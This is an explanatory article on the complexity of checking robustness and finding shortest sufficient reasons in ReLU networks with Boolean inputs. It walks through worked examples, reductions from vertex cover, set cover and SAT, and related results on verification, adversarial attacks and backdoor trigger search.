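# The Complexity of Checking Robustness and Finding Shortest Sufficient Reasons in ReLU Networks with Boolean Inputs

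## The two questions and the networks they are asked about

A ReLU network is a layered neural network in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When each of the n input features is a yes/no fact, such as whether an applicant has prior work experience, and the final answer is also yes or no, the network computes a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n zeros and ones. The weights and biases determine this function completely, but reading them seldom explains why a particular input received its answer.

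Two questions about a single decision have exact answers. The first is how many features of the input would have to change, at minimum, to flip the decision. The second is what the smallest set of features is that fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with an imagined journal whose software rejects a paper. In answer to the first, the editor might tell the author that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. In answer to the second, the editor might say that the paper has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the software rejects every such paper regardless of its content.

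A computer could answer both questions by running the network on all 2ⁿ inputs, but for n = 50 features there are more than 10¹⁵ of them. Complexity theory classifies problems by the computing time they need, which lets us ask precisely whether a much faster method exists.

### From layers of neurons to a Boolean function

Barceló and colleagues define the networks as follows. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be an input of zeros and ones. A network with k layers has weight matrices W₁, …, Wₖ and bias vectors b₁, …, bₖ. The computation starts with v₀ = x and proceeds layer by layer:

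vᵢ = relu(vᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, k − 1,

where relu(z) = max(0, z) acts on each entry separately. The last layer has a single neuron. It computes z = vₖ₋₁Wₖ + bₖ, and the network outputs 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 if z < 0.

A network with k = 1 has no hidden layer and is called a perceptron. It applies a threshold to one weighted sum of the features. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three features, A, B and C, that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. This reduces to a short logical rule, since either A or B is enough to reach the threshold when C is 0, and both are needed when C is 1. In the networks studied there, every neuron has a threshold of this kind and so computes a Boolean function. The hidden neurons of a ReLU network instead output arbitrary non-negative numbers, and only the final threshold turns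 them into a yes or a no.

The weights and biases are rational numbers, so each network has a finite description. This is hardly a restriction in practice, since computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which are fractions. Barceló and colleagues define the size of a fraction p/q as log₂ p + log₂ q, roughly the number of binary digits needed to write it, and the size of a network as the total over all its weights and biases. This size matters for the theory because an algorithm's running time is measured against the size of its input, and a network with very long weights counts as a large input even if it has few neurons.

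During training, networks usually end in a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rather than a threshold, because training methods use the slope to adjust the weights and a threshold is flat everywhere except at its jump. After training, only the decision matters. Since σ is increasing and σ(0) = 1/2, σ(z) ≥ 1/2 exactly when z ≥ 0, so replacing the sigmoid with a threshold changes no decision. A stricter cut-off only shifts the final bias. For example, a lender who approves applications when σ(z) ≥ 0.9 requires z ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.197. Although ln 9 is irrational, there are finitely many inputs, so some rational number close to it gives the same decisions.

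A network with four features and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = relu(x₁)

h₂ = relu(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)

output 1 exactly when h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ 0.

The neuron h₁ simply copies x₁. The sum inside h₂ takes one of the values −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into 0, so h₂ is 1 when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore 1 when at least one of the two neurons is 1, and the network computes

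x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄).

Nine of the sixteen inputs get the answer 1: the eight with x₁ = 1, and (0,1,1,1).

A perceptron with weights 3, 1, 1, 1 and bias −3 computes the same function. Complexity results relate the time needed to answer a question about a function to the size of the description an algorithm receives, such as a ReLU network, perceptron or decision diagram. The same question can be easier to answer from one description of a function than from another.

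### How many features must change

The Hamming distance d(x, y) between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. The minimum change at x is the smallest d(x, y) over all inputs y that get the opposite decision from x. Shi and colleagues call this number the robustness of x and set it to infinity when the function is constant.

At the input (1,1,1,1), both hidden neurons of the example output 1, so the final sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the decision is 1. Flipping x₁ alone gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and flipping any one of the other features switches off h₂ and gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Both sums still meet the threshold, so the decision stays at 1. Flipping x₁ and x₂ together switches off both neurons, the sum falls to −1, and the decision becomes 0. The minimum change at (1,1,1,1) is therefore 2. The pair must include x₁, because flipping all three other features while x₁ stays at 1 leaves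 the decision at 1.

Minimum change is measured for the network's decision on a particular input, and it can vary between inputs. At (0,0,0,0), the same network outputs 0, and flipping x₁ alone changes the output, so the minimum change there is 1.

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes/no problems, so researchers add a number k to the input. Given a network, an input x and a number k, the robustness query is whether the decision at x stays the same under every change of at most k features. At (1,1,1,1) the answer is yes for k = 1 and no for k = 2. Barceló and colleagues study the complementary problem, called "minimum change required", which is whether some input y with d(x, y) ≤ k gets the opposite decision. Yes/no queries can also be used to find the minimum change itself. Each query can halve the range of candidate values, so an input with 1,000 features needs only about ten queries.

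### Which features settle the answer

A completion of a set S of features is any input that agrees with x on S; the features outside S can take any values. The set S is a sufficient reason for the decision at x if every completion of S gets the same decision as x. The sufficiency check is the problem of deciding whether a given set is a sufficient reason for a given network's decision at a given input.

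The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, because its only completion is x itself, and adding features to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient. The interesting sufficient reasons are therefore the small ones, and "small" can mean two things. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. It is shortest if no other sufficient reason for the same decision has fewer features. Testing single removals is enough for subset-minimality because, as *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes, if a smaller part of a sufficient reason is still sufficient, then some single feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. A shortest sufficient reason is always subset-minimal, but Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a subset-minimal one need not be shortest.

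The four-feature network shows the difference between shortest and subset-minimal sufficient reasons at (1,1,1,1). The network outputs 1 on all eight completions of {x₁}, because x₁ = 1 is enough by itself. The empty set is not a sufficient reason, since the network outputs 0 on (0,0,0,0), so {x₁} is the shortest sufficient reason. The set {x₂, x₃, x₄} is also sufficient, because the network outputs 1 on both of its completions, (1,1,1,1) and (0,1,1,1). If x₂ is removed, (0,0,1,1) becomes a completion, and the network outputs 0 on it. Removing x₃ or x₄ has the same effect. Hence {x₂, x₃, x₄} is subset-minimal, although it is three times as long as the shortest sufficient reason. The set {x₁, x₂} is sufficient but neither shortest nor subset-minimal, because x₂ is unnecessary.

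A simple procedure finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason. It starts with all the features, goes through them one at a time, and drops each feature whose removal leaves the set sufficient. The result depends on the order. If the procedure tries x₁ first, it drops x₁ and then has to keep the other three. If it tries any other feature first, it ends with {x₁}. The procedure gives no way to tell which order leads to a shortest set. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports from experiments that subset-minimal explanations are easier to compute than those with the fewest features, sometimes far easier.

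If changing only the features in some set C can flip the decision, every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from C. Otherwise, one could hold the sufficient reason fixed and still flip the decision by changing C. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every such C is a sufficient reason, because the features outside it do not include any complete C. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) call the subset-minimal sets C contrastive explanations. They state the relation as a duality, in that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. At (1,1,1,1), the contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₄}, so the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

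With Boolean features, the minimum change is the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. A small minimum change does not guarantee a short sufficient reason. For example, the parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of features are 1, so changing any single feature flips its decision, but every sufficient reason contains all n features. Conversely, *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) proves that if every input has a sufficient reason with at most k features, then at most k changes are enough to flip any decision of a non-constant function. This holds because, for any input x and any input y with the opposite decision, copying the values in y's sufficient reason into x changes at most k features and gives x the same decision as y.

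### Origin and names

Both questions come from work on Bayesian network classifiers, which answer yes when the probability of the positive class, given the observed features, reaches a threshold. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche converted such classifiers into ordered decision diagrams, which test the features in a fixed order, and used the diagrams to compute subset-minimal sufficient reasons. They also applied the diagrams to verification in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). Shi et al. and Barceló et al. both trace the robustness query to that second paper. Barceló et al. then posed the two questions for ReLU networks.

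An ordinary classifier can have many subset-minimal sufficient reasons. In a case study, Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes. Its prediction for one Republican had 30 subset-minimal sufficient reasons, and the two shortest consisted of nine votes each. Over all possible voting records, the classifier had 506 such reasons, each 9 to 13 votes long, so even the shortest included more than half of the features.

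The field's terminology varies more than its definitions. In logic, an implicant of a Boolean function is a combination of feature values that forces the function to be 1, and a prime implicant is one that stops being an implicant if any value is dropped. For a decision of 1, a sufficient reason is an implicant that agrees with the input, and a subset-minimal sufficient reason is a prime implicant that agrees with the input. For a decision of 0, the same holds with the negated function. Shih and colleagues used the term prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed them "sufficient reasons", and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that some authors prefer "abductive explanations".

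Darwiche and Hirth reserve the term "sufficient reason" for subset-minimal sets, whereas Barceló and colleagues apply it to any set that fixes the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues use "weak abductive explanation" when they do not require minimality, and *ExplAIner* (2026) uses "minimum abductive explanation" for a shortest one. Complexity theorists use the term "certificate". A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Barceló and colleagues, objected that a sufficient reason is the same as a certificate of a Boolean function, a well-known textbook concept.

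| Notion | Other names |
|---|---|
| Minimum change | Robustness of an instance; size of the smallest contrastive explanation |
| Sufficient reason | Weak abductive explanation; certificate; implicant that agrees with the input |
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | PI-explanation; abductive explanation (AXp); in some papers simply "sufficient reason" |
| Shortest sufficient reason | Minimum sufficient reason; minimum abductive explanation; cardinally minimal sufficient reason |

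### What the quantifiers say about difficulty

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times Nᶜ steps, where N is the size of the input and c is a fixed number. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have such algorithms. Running a ReLU network on a single input takes polynomial time, since it involves only multiplications, additions and comparisons. The two questions are difficult because the words "there is" and "every" in them range over exponentially many inputs or sets.

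If changing at most k features of an input x can flip the network's decision, an input y produced by such a change proves it. Checking the proof means counting the features on which x and y differ and running the network on both, which takes polynomial time. For the example network, (0,0,1,1) proves that the minimum change at (1,1,1,1) is at most 2. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time, as this one can. Membership in NP does not imply that such a proof is easy to find.

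By contrast, the statement "every completion of S gets the same decision" can be refuted by a single completion with a different decision, but has no obvious short proof when it is true. For example, (0,0,1,1) refutes the claim that {x₃, x₄} is a sufficient reason at (1,1,1,1). Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP. This class includes the sufficiency check and also the robustness query, where the decision must stay the same under every change of at most k features.

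The search for a shortest sufficient reason combines "there is" and "for every": there is a set S of at most k features such that, for every completion of S, the decision is the same. S alone is no longer a proof that a checker can verify quickly, because the checker must still determine whether S is sufficient. Statements with one "there is" followed by one "for every", and then a condition that a computer can check in polynomial time, define the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Barceló and colleagues describe the same class as the problems that NP could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. Here the oracle would determine whether a proposed S has a completion with the wrong decision.

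Trying every set with each of its completions means checking 3ⁿ pairs, which is 81 for the four-feature network and about 7 × 10²³ for 50 features. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason is easier, because the procedure that drops features one at a time needs only n sufficiency checks.

Complexity theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of the inputs of one problem into inputs of another that preserves the answer. For example, the sufficiency check reduces to the robustness query. Given a network, an input x and a set S, the reduction removes the features in S from the network and adds their constant contributions to the biases of the first layer. The new network takes the other n − |S| features and gives the same outputs as the original network on the completions of S. So S is a sufficient reason exactly when the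 new network's decision stays the same under every change of at most n − |S| features, which includes every possible change. In the example, with S = {x₁} and x₁ = 1, the neuron h₁ becomes the constant 1, and the final sum h₁ + h₂ − 1 becomes h₂. Since h₂ is never negative, the decision stays the same however the remaining three features change. A fast method for the robustness query would therefore give a fast method for the sufficiency check, so the robustness query is at least as hard.

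A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is SAT. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, uses the version that consists of deciding whether some input makes a given Boolean circuit output 1. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, each problem is complete for the class its quantifiers suggest: the minimum-change problem is NP-complete, the sufficiency check is coNP-complete, and the shortest-sufficient-reason problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

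Results of this kind concern the worst case over all networks, so a particular network, such as the four-feature one, may still have answers that are easy to find. They are also conditional, since an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. In addition, no polynomial-time algorithm can translate a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem into a single SAT question unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, which most complexity theorists also consider very unlikely. If P did equal NP, all these classes would equal P, and both questions would have polynomial-time algorithms.

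Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on December 3, 2026, in "Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture", that P versus NP was still open and that researchers generally believe the two classes are different. The proofs in the title, which Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late November, separate VP from VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for calculations with a broader range of values than 0 and 1. Nobody knows whether these proofs bring a proof of P ≠ NP any closer.

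## Proofs that robustness is hard to check

Questions about ReLU networks are hard in the worst case because ReLU neurons can carry out logic. A Boolean circuit consists of NOT, AND and OR gates, and one gate's output can feed several others. Barceló and colleagues translate any such circuit into a ReLU network that computes the same function. The translation takes polynomial time, so a fast method for answering a question about ReLU networks would also answer it quickly for circuits.

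### Neurons as logic gates

On inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU neurons compute the three basic logical operations:

NOT x = relu(1 − x)

x₁ AND … AND xₙ = relu(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1))

x₁ OR … OR xₙ = relu(1 − relu(1 − x₁ − … − xₙ))

In the AND neuron, the sum inside the ReLU equals 1 if all n inputs are 1, and is 0 or less otherwise. The neuron h₂ = relu(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) in the four-feature example is an AND gate. OR takes two neurons. The inner one outputs 1 only when every input is 0, and the outer one negates that output. Each gate outputs 0 or 1 whenever its inputs are 0 or 1, so one gate's output can be the next gate's input.

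A circuit's wires may skip levels, but each layer of a network takes input only from the layer before it. Barceló and colleagues therefore carry values across the skipped levels with neurons that compute relu(x), which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and they give weight 0 to every connection that the circuit lacks. The final neuron applies the threshold to 2x − 1, which is 1 for x = 1 and −1 for x = 0.

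This translation is enough to prove the minimum-change problem NP-hard. To decide whether a circuit with n inputs is satisfiable, one can build the equivalent network and run it on the all-zero input. If the output is 1, the circuit is satisfiable. If it is 0, the remaining question is whether changing at most n features can flip the decision. Since every feature may change, the answer is yes exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1. Deciding whether such an input exists is the NP-complete problem SAT. In this argument, the limit on the number of changes restricts nothing, and the circuit may be deep. Barceló and colleagues use a different reduction, in which the limit matters and a very simple network is enough.

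### From vertex cover to minimum change

A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one endpoint of every edge. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices is NP-complete. The reduction creates a feature xᵥ for each vertex v, where xᵥ = 1 means that v is in the set. It also creates a network that computes the AND of (xᵤ OR xᵥ) over all edges between vertices u and v. This network outputs 1 exactly when the chosen vertices form a vertex cover.

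The starting input is all zeros, which represents the empty set of vertices. The network outputs 0 on this input if the graph has at least one edge. Flipping k features means choosing k vertices, and the decision changes exactly when those vertices cover every edge. The minimum change is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, so an algorithm that could find the minimum change quickly could also find that size quickly.

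This network needs only one hidden layer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a construction that includes it as a special case. For each edge (u, v), the network has one hidden neuron, relu(1 − xᵤ − xᵥ), which outputs 1 if the set contains neither endpoint and 0 otherwise. The output neuron has bias 0 and gives each hidden neuron the weight −1, so its sum reaches the threshold only when all the hidden neurons output 0.

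For a triangle with vertices a, b and c, the network has three features and three hidden neurons:

| Features set to 1 | relu(1 − xₐ − x_b) | relu(1 − xₐ − x_c) | relu(1 − x_b − x_c) | Final sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing b or c alone also leaves one edge uncovered, because the triangle is symmetric. No single flip changes the decision, but flipping any two features does, so the minimum change is 2.

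A graph with n vertices and m edges gives a network with n features and m hidden neurons, whose weights are all 0 or −1 and whose biases are all 0 or 1. The problem is therefore hard even for shallow networks with small weights. Barceló and colleagues observe that all their hardness proofs for ReLU networks work with a small, fixed number of layers. The minimum-change problem needs at least one hidden layer to be hard, unless P = NP, because a network without hidden layers is a perceptron, for which the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

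### Checking a sufficient reason

Deciding whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for every assignment of its variables, is coNP-complete. To reduce this problem to the sufficiency check, Barceló and colleagues translate the formula into a network and run it on the all-zero input. If the output is 0, the formula is not a tautology. If it is 1, they check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output. Every input is a completion of the empty set, so the empty set is sufficient exactly when the formula is a tautology. Even checking whether a network gives the same output for every input is therefore coNP-hard.

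One hidden layer is enough here too. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses a neuron that detects when a clause, an OR of variables and negated variables, fails. For example, x₁ OR (NOT x₂) OR x₃ fails only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The neuron relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 on that combination and 0 on the other seven. For a formula that is an AND of such clauses, combining one neuron per clause with the output neuron of the triangle network gives a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. If this network outputs 0 on the all-zero input, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that decision exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-complete.

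Checking whether a set S of features is a sufficient reason is a robustness question in which only the features outside S, the free features, may change. A program that can search for a decision-flipping change while holding some features fixed can therefore also check sufficient reasons. The number of free features limits how much computation the check needs. If S leaves only 10 features free, it takes at most 1,024 runs of the network, one for each way of setting those features.

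### Approximate answers are hard too

Weng and colleagues proved that even a good estimate of the minimum change, which might be enough in practice, is hard to guarantee. Their reduction starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given collection that together contain all of n elements. The network has one feature per set and one hidden neuron per element. Each hidden neuron computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of chosen sets that contain its element, so it outputs 1 if the element is uncovered and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 when all the hidden neurons output 0. The minimum change from the all-zero input is therefore the size of the smallest set cover. Vertex cover is the case in which the elements are edges and each set contains the edges that meet at one vertex.

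Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set cover within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the smallest, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows and ln 1,000 is about 6.9. Because the reduction preserves sizes exactly, the same limit applies to approximating the minimum change for networks with n hidden neurons. Weng and colleagues also proved this limit for real-valued inputs, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes. The limit also applies to certified lower bounds, which guarantee that no smaller change flips the decision, because multiplying a bound that is always within a factor α of the true value by α gives an equally accurate upper estimate.

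For networks that encode set cover, the logarithmic limit is nearly the best possible, because a greedy algorithm that always picks the set covering the most uncovered elements stays within a factor of about ln n of the minimum. For ReLU networks in general, a padding argument rules out far weaker guarantees. It starts with the clause-detecting network for a formula that has m variables and c clauses and is false on the all-zero input. It then adds M new features and one hidden neuron that computes their AND, with output weight c. This weight is enough to offset every failed clause, so the network outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all M new features are 1. Starting from all zeros, the minimum number of features that must change to flip the output is at most m if the formula is satisfiable, and M if it is not. With M = 1,000m, an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of 999 would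 decide satisfiability. Since M can be any fixed multiple of m, no constant factor is achievable in polynomial time unless P = NP, even with one hidden layer.

### Attacking a network and training a robust one

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the complexity of attacking a ReLU classifier with that of finding parameters that make it robust, when inputs have a fixed number of digits. An attack is a change to the input that flips the classifier's decision. Deciding whether an attack exists within a given distance is NP-complete, so checking that none exists is coNP-complete. Deciding whether some permitted choice of parameters makes the classifier robust at even one given input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

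Their proof of the second result starts from a formula z(θ, y), where θ and y are groups of variables. Deciding whether some θ makes z false for every y is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In the reduction, θ becomes the network's adjustable parameters, which may be 0 or 1, and y becomes its input. The network outputs 0 at a starting point whose entries are all 1/2. At every other input in the permitted region, it rounds the entries to 0 or 1 and outputs the truth value of z, so it is robust at the starting point exactly when θ makes z false for every y. The idea also works with Boolean inputs if we add a feature t, have the network compute t AND z(θ, y), start from the all-zero input, and allow any number of entries to change.

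Marro and Lombardi's problem includes a rule for which parameters are permitted, because a developer who could choose any weights could set them all to 0 and get a constant classifier, which is perfectly robust but useless. The problem does not require the classifier to be accurate.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this gap helps explain why researchers have repeatedly broken new defences against attacks. They cite the fact that "there is, for every" formulas are much harder for logic solvers in practice than plain satisfiability problems. This evidence is indirect, because attacks on trained networks often succeed quickly even though attacking is NP-hard in the worst case.

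A defence that acts when the classifier is in use also reverses the gap. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an attack on each incoming input and refuses to classify it if a change within distance ε would flip the decision. If an attacker flips the decision by altering an input by at most ε, an exact version of the defence rejects the altered input, because the original lies within ε of it and has a different decision. Running this defence is NP-hard, while defeating it with changes larger than ε is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

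### Real-valued inputs

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns real-valued inputs, such as sensor readings. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The underlying problem, reachability, is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies others. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found flaws in both halves of the proof.

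To show that reachability is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a suitable input and running the network on it. But a guess must have polynomial length, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. Once these states are fixed, every equation in the network is linear, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a suitable input with those states exists. Their 2022 paper also showed that if a suitable input exists, then one exists whose length is polynomial in the size of the problem, so guessing an input works too.

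This argument also gives a fast algorithm for networks with few ReLUs, since r ReLUs have at most 2ʳ combinations of states. The algorithm does not work for Boolean inputs, because linear programming may return fractional values. With Boolean inputs, two hidden neurons are enough for NP-hardness. For positive whole numbers w₁, …, wₙ and t, let s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The sum relu(s − t) + relu(t − s) equals |s − t|, so a network can output 1 exactly when s = t. Deciding whether any Boolean input makes s equal t is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers may have many digits.

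The other flaw lay in the proof of hardness, which encodes a formula in a network and must prevent real inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a small component for each input x, computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and claimed that its output stays between 0 and ε only when x is close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange noticed that its output at x = 2ε is 0. In fact, it lies between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1, so the component excludes nothing. Their replacement computes

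relu(1/2 − x) + relu(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = |x − 1/2| − 1/2,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this flaw in a different way in an extended version of their paper, but according to Sälzer and Lange they left the one about NP membership in place.

Sälzer and Lange then proved that reachability remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, their network adds up |xᵢ − 1/2| over all the inputs and subtracts the outputs of the neurons that check the clauses. When every input is between 0 and 1, the result can reach n/2 only if each input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. Reachability also remains NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are limited to 0, one positive value and one negative value.

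Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, built a network that needs no component to exclude fractional inputs. For each variable x, the network computes one number for x and one for its negation. The number for the negation falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1/2, then stays at 0. The number for x stays at 0 until x reaches 1/2, then rises to 1 as x rises to 1. The network adds up the numbers in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and outputs the total over all clauses. On a Boolean input, this total is the number of satisfied clauses. On a real input, it is never higher than on the Boolean input obtained by rounding each entry, with 1/2 rounded down. The maximum output is therefore the same over real inputs as over Boolean ones, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when this maximum equals the number of clauses.

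This property is specific to Wurm's network. For instance, a network that outputs 1 when |x − 1/2| − 1/2 ≥ 0 gives the same answer at both Boolean inputs, x = 0 and x = 1, but a different one at every point between them, so a tiny change to either input can flip its decision. A counterexample with fractional entries therefore does not refute a claim about Boolean features.

### Quantifiers and the level of difficulty

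Wurm shows that the pattern of "there is" and "for every" in a question limits its complexity for real inputs, as it does for Boolean ones. Linear equations and inequalities, joined by AND and OR, can describe the full computation of a ReLU network with fixed weights, and their total length grows in proportion to the network's size. A theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 places statements about such formulas at the level of the polynomial hierarchy that matches their alternating quantifiers. A property of the form "there is an input" is therefore in NP, one of the form "for every input" is in coNP, and one of the form "there is, for every" is in Σ₂ᵖ.

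The pattern gives only an upper bound, and a separate reduction must show that the problem is really that hard. Wurm's results for ReLU networks include the following, where Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ for statements that begin with "for every":

| Question | Pattern | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can a permitted input produce an unsafe output? | there is an input | NP-complete |
| Does raising a certain feature never lower the output? | for every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
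| Can a trigger with values from a finite list force a certain class? | there is a trigger, for every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does every input have a small change that flips its decision? | for every input, there is a change | in Π₂ᵖ; hardness unknown |
| Can weights within given tolerances produce an unsafe output? | there are weights and an input | ∃ℝ-complete |

The question about triggers comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a certain patch of pixels makes the network choose a certain class. To find a trigger, one takes the features in the patch as given and searches for values that force the decision. Finding a sufficient reason is closely related, except that the values are given and the search is for the features. Wurm's hardness proof requires the trigger's values to come from a finite list. If they could be any real numbers, an attacker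 could set an entry to 1/2, which makes both a variable and its negation false in the formula network, and the reduction would fail. Whether the real-valued problem is equally hard remains open.

The problem in the last row of the table breaks the pattern. It contains only "there is", yet it is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. No level of the polynomial hierarchy is known to contain this class. The problem is hard because a neuron multiplies its weights by the outputs of other neurons. These products stay linear if only the inputs are unknown, but if the weights are unknown too, the network multiplies unknowns by each other. Suppose the same unknown weight θ appears on two consecutive connections, and the input is 1. The output is then θ², and requiring it to equal 2 forces θ = √2. This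 number is irrational, so a short proof cannot simply write down the weight as a fraction.

Wurm proved that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLUs, in which every neuron outputs its weighted sum. With fixed weights, linear programming answers the same question for these networks in polynomial time. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if each weight may vary only within a very narrow interval. The proof requires some weights to appear on two connections, as they do in convolutional networks, and Wurm leaves open the case where every connection has its own weight.

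Marro and Lombardi's training problem also involves unknown weights, but it is in Σ₂ᵖ because the permitted parameters have short descriptions. Wurm found the same contrast in the problem of repairing a network by changing a few of its weights. That problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if the new weights must come from a finite grid, but if they can be any real numbers that satisfy linear constraints, Wurm only shows that it is in a class one level above ∃ℝ.

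### Worst-case hardness and trained networks

Unless P = NP, no program can answer every robustness query about ReLU networks both quickly and correctly. This hardness result concerns the whole family of networks that the reduction builds from graphs of every size, and individual networks in that family can still be easy to check. For example, the triangle network outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are 1. A perceptron with three weights of 1 and a bias of −2 computes the same function, so the triangle network's minimum change is easy to find.

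Training does not normally produce networks that encode graph problems. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise, and that results about typical cases would require assumptions about the training data. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. However, Wurm cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that exact verification stays hard, under a standard assumption, even when small random errors affect every weight and bias.

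Results on trained networks are more encouraging. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive states. Reluplex still proved several safety properties, because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. Weng and colleagues report that checking a single input of a network this size could take a few hours. Their own method gives only lower bounds, but on small networks it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, and its bounds were within a factor of two to three of Reluplex's exact values. This is consistent with their hardness theorem, which rules out only a guarantee for all networks. Marro and Lombardi combined seven heuristic attacks on small image classifiers and found that the combination overestimated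 the true minimum distance by only 2 to 5 percent on average.

All these experiments used real-valued inputs and networks that weren't designed to be hard to check. But anyone can use the reductions to build hard networks, by turning a hard graph problem into a network with one hidden layer and weights of 0 and −1. A verifier's good record on ordinary trained networks is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a network whose supplier wants the check to fail.

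## Proofs that shortest sufficient reasons are harder to find

Checking whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features is in Σ₂ᵖ, because it asks whether there is a set of at most k features whose values guarantee the decision for every setting of the other features. This is only an upper limit on the problem's difficulty, so Barceló and colleagues had to prove separately that it is as hard as any problem in the class.

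"There is" and "for every" each make the question hard on their own. When k = 0, only "for every" remains, and the question is whether the network's output is constant, which is coNP-hard to decide. The hardness of "there is" follows from the vertex cover problem on graphs. Let a network have one feature per vertex and one hidden neuron relu(xᵤ + xᵥ − 1) per edge, and let it output 1 when these neurons add up to at least 1, and 0 otherwise. On the all-zero input it outputs 0. Fixing some features at 0 guarantees this output exactly when every edge has an endpoint among them, since setting both endpoints of an uncovered edge to 1 would change the output to 1. The sufficient reasons for this input are therefore the vertex covers of the graph. Checking whether a set of vertices is a cover is easy, but deciding whether a cover with at most k vertices exists is NP-complete.

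A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that for an OR of ANDs without negations, such as this network's function, a shortest sufficient reason is easy to find when the output is 1 and NP-hard to find when it is 0. When the output is 1, the smallest AND that the input satisfies gives a shortest sufficient reason.

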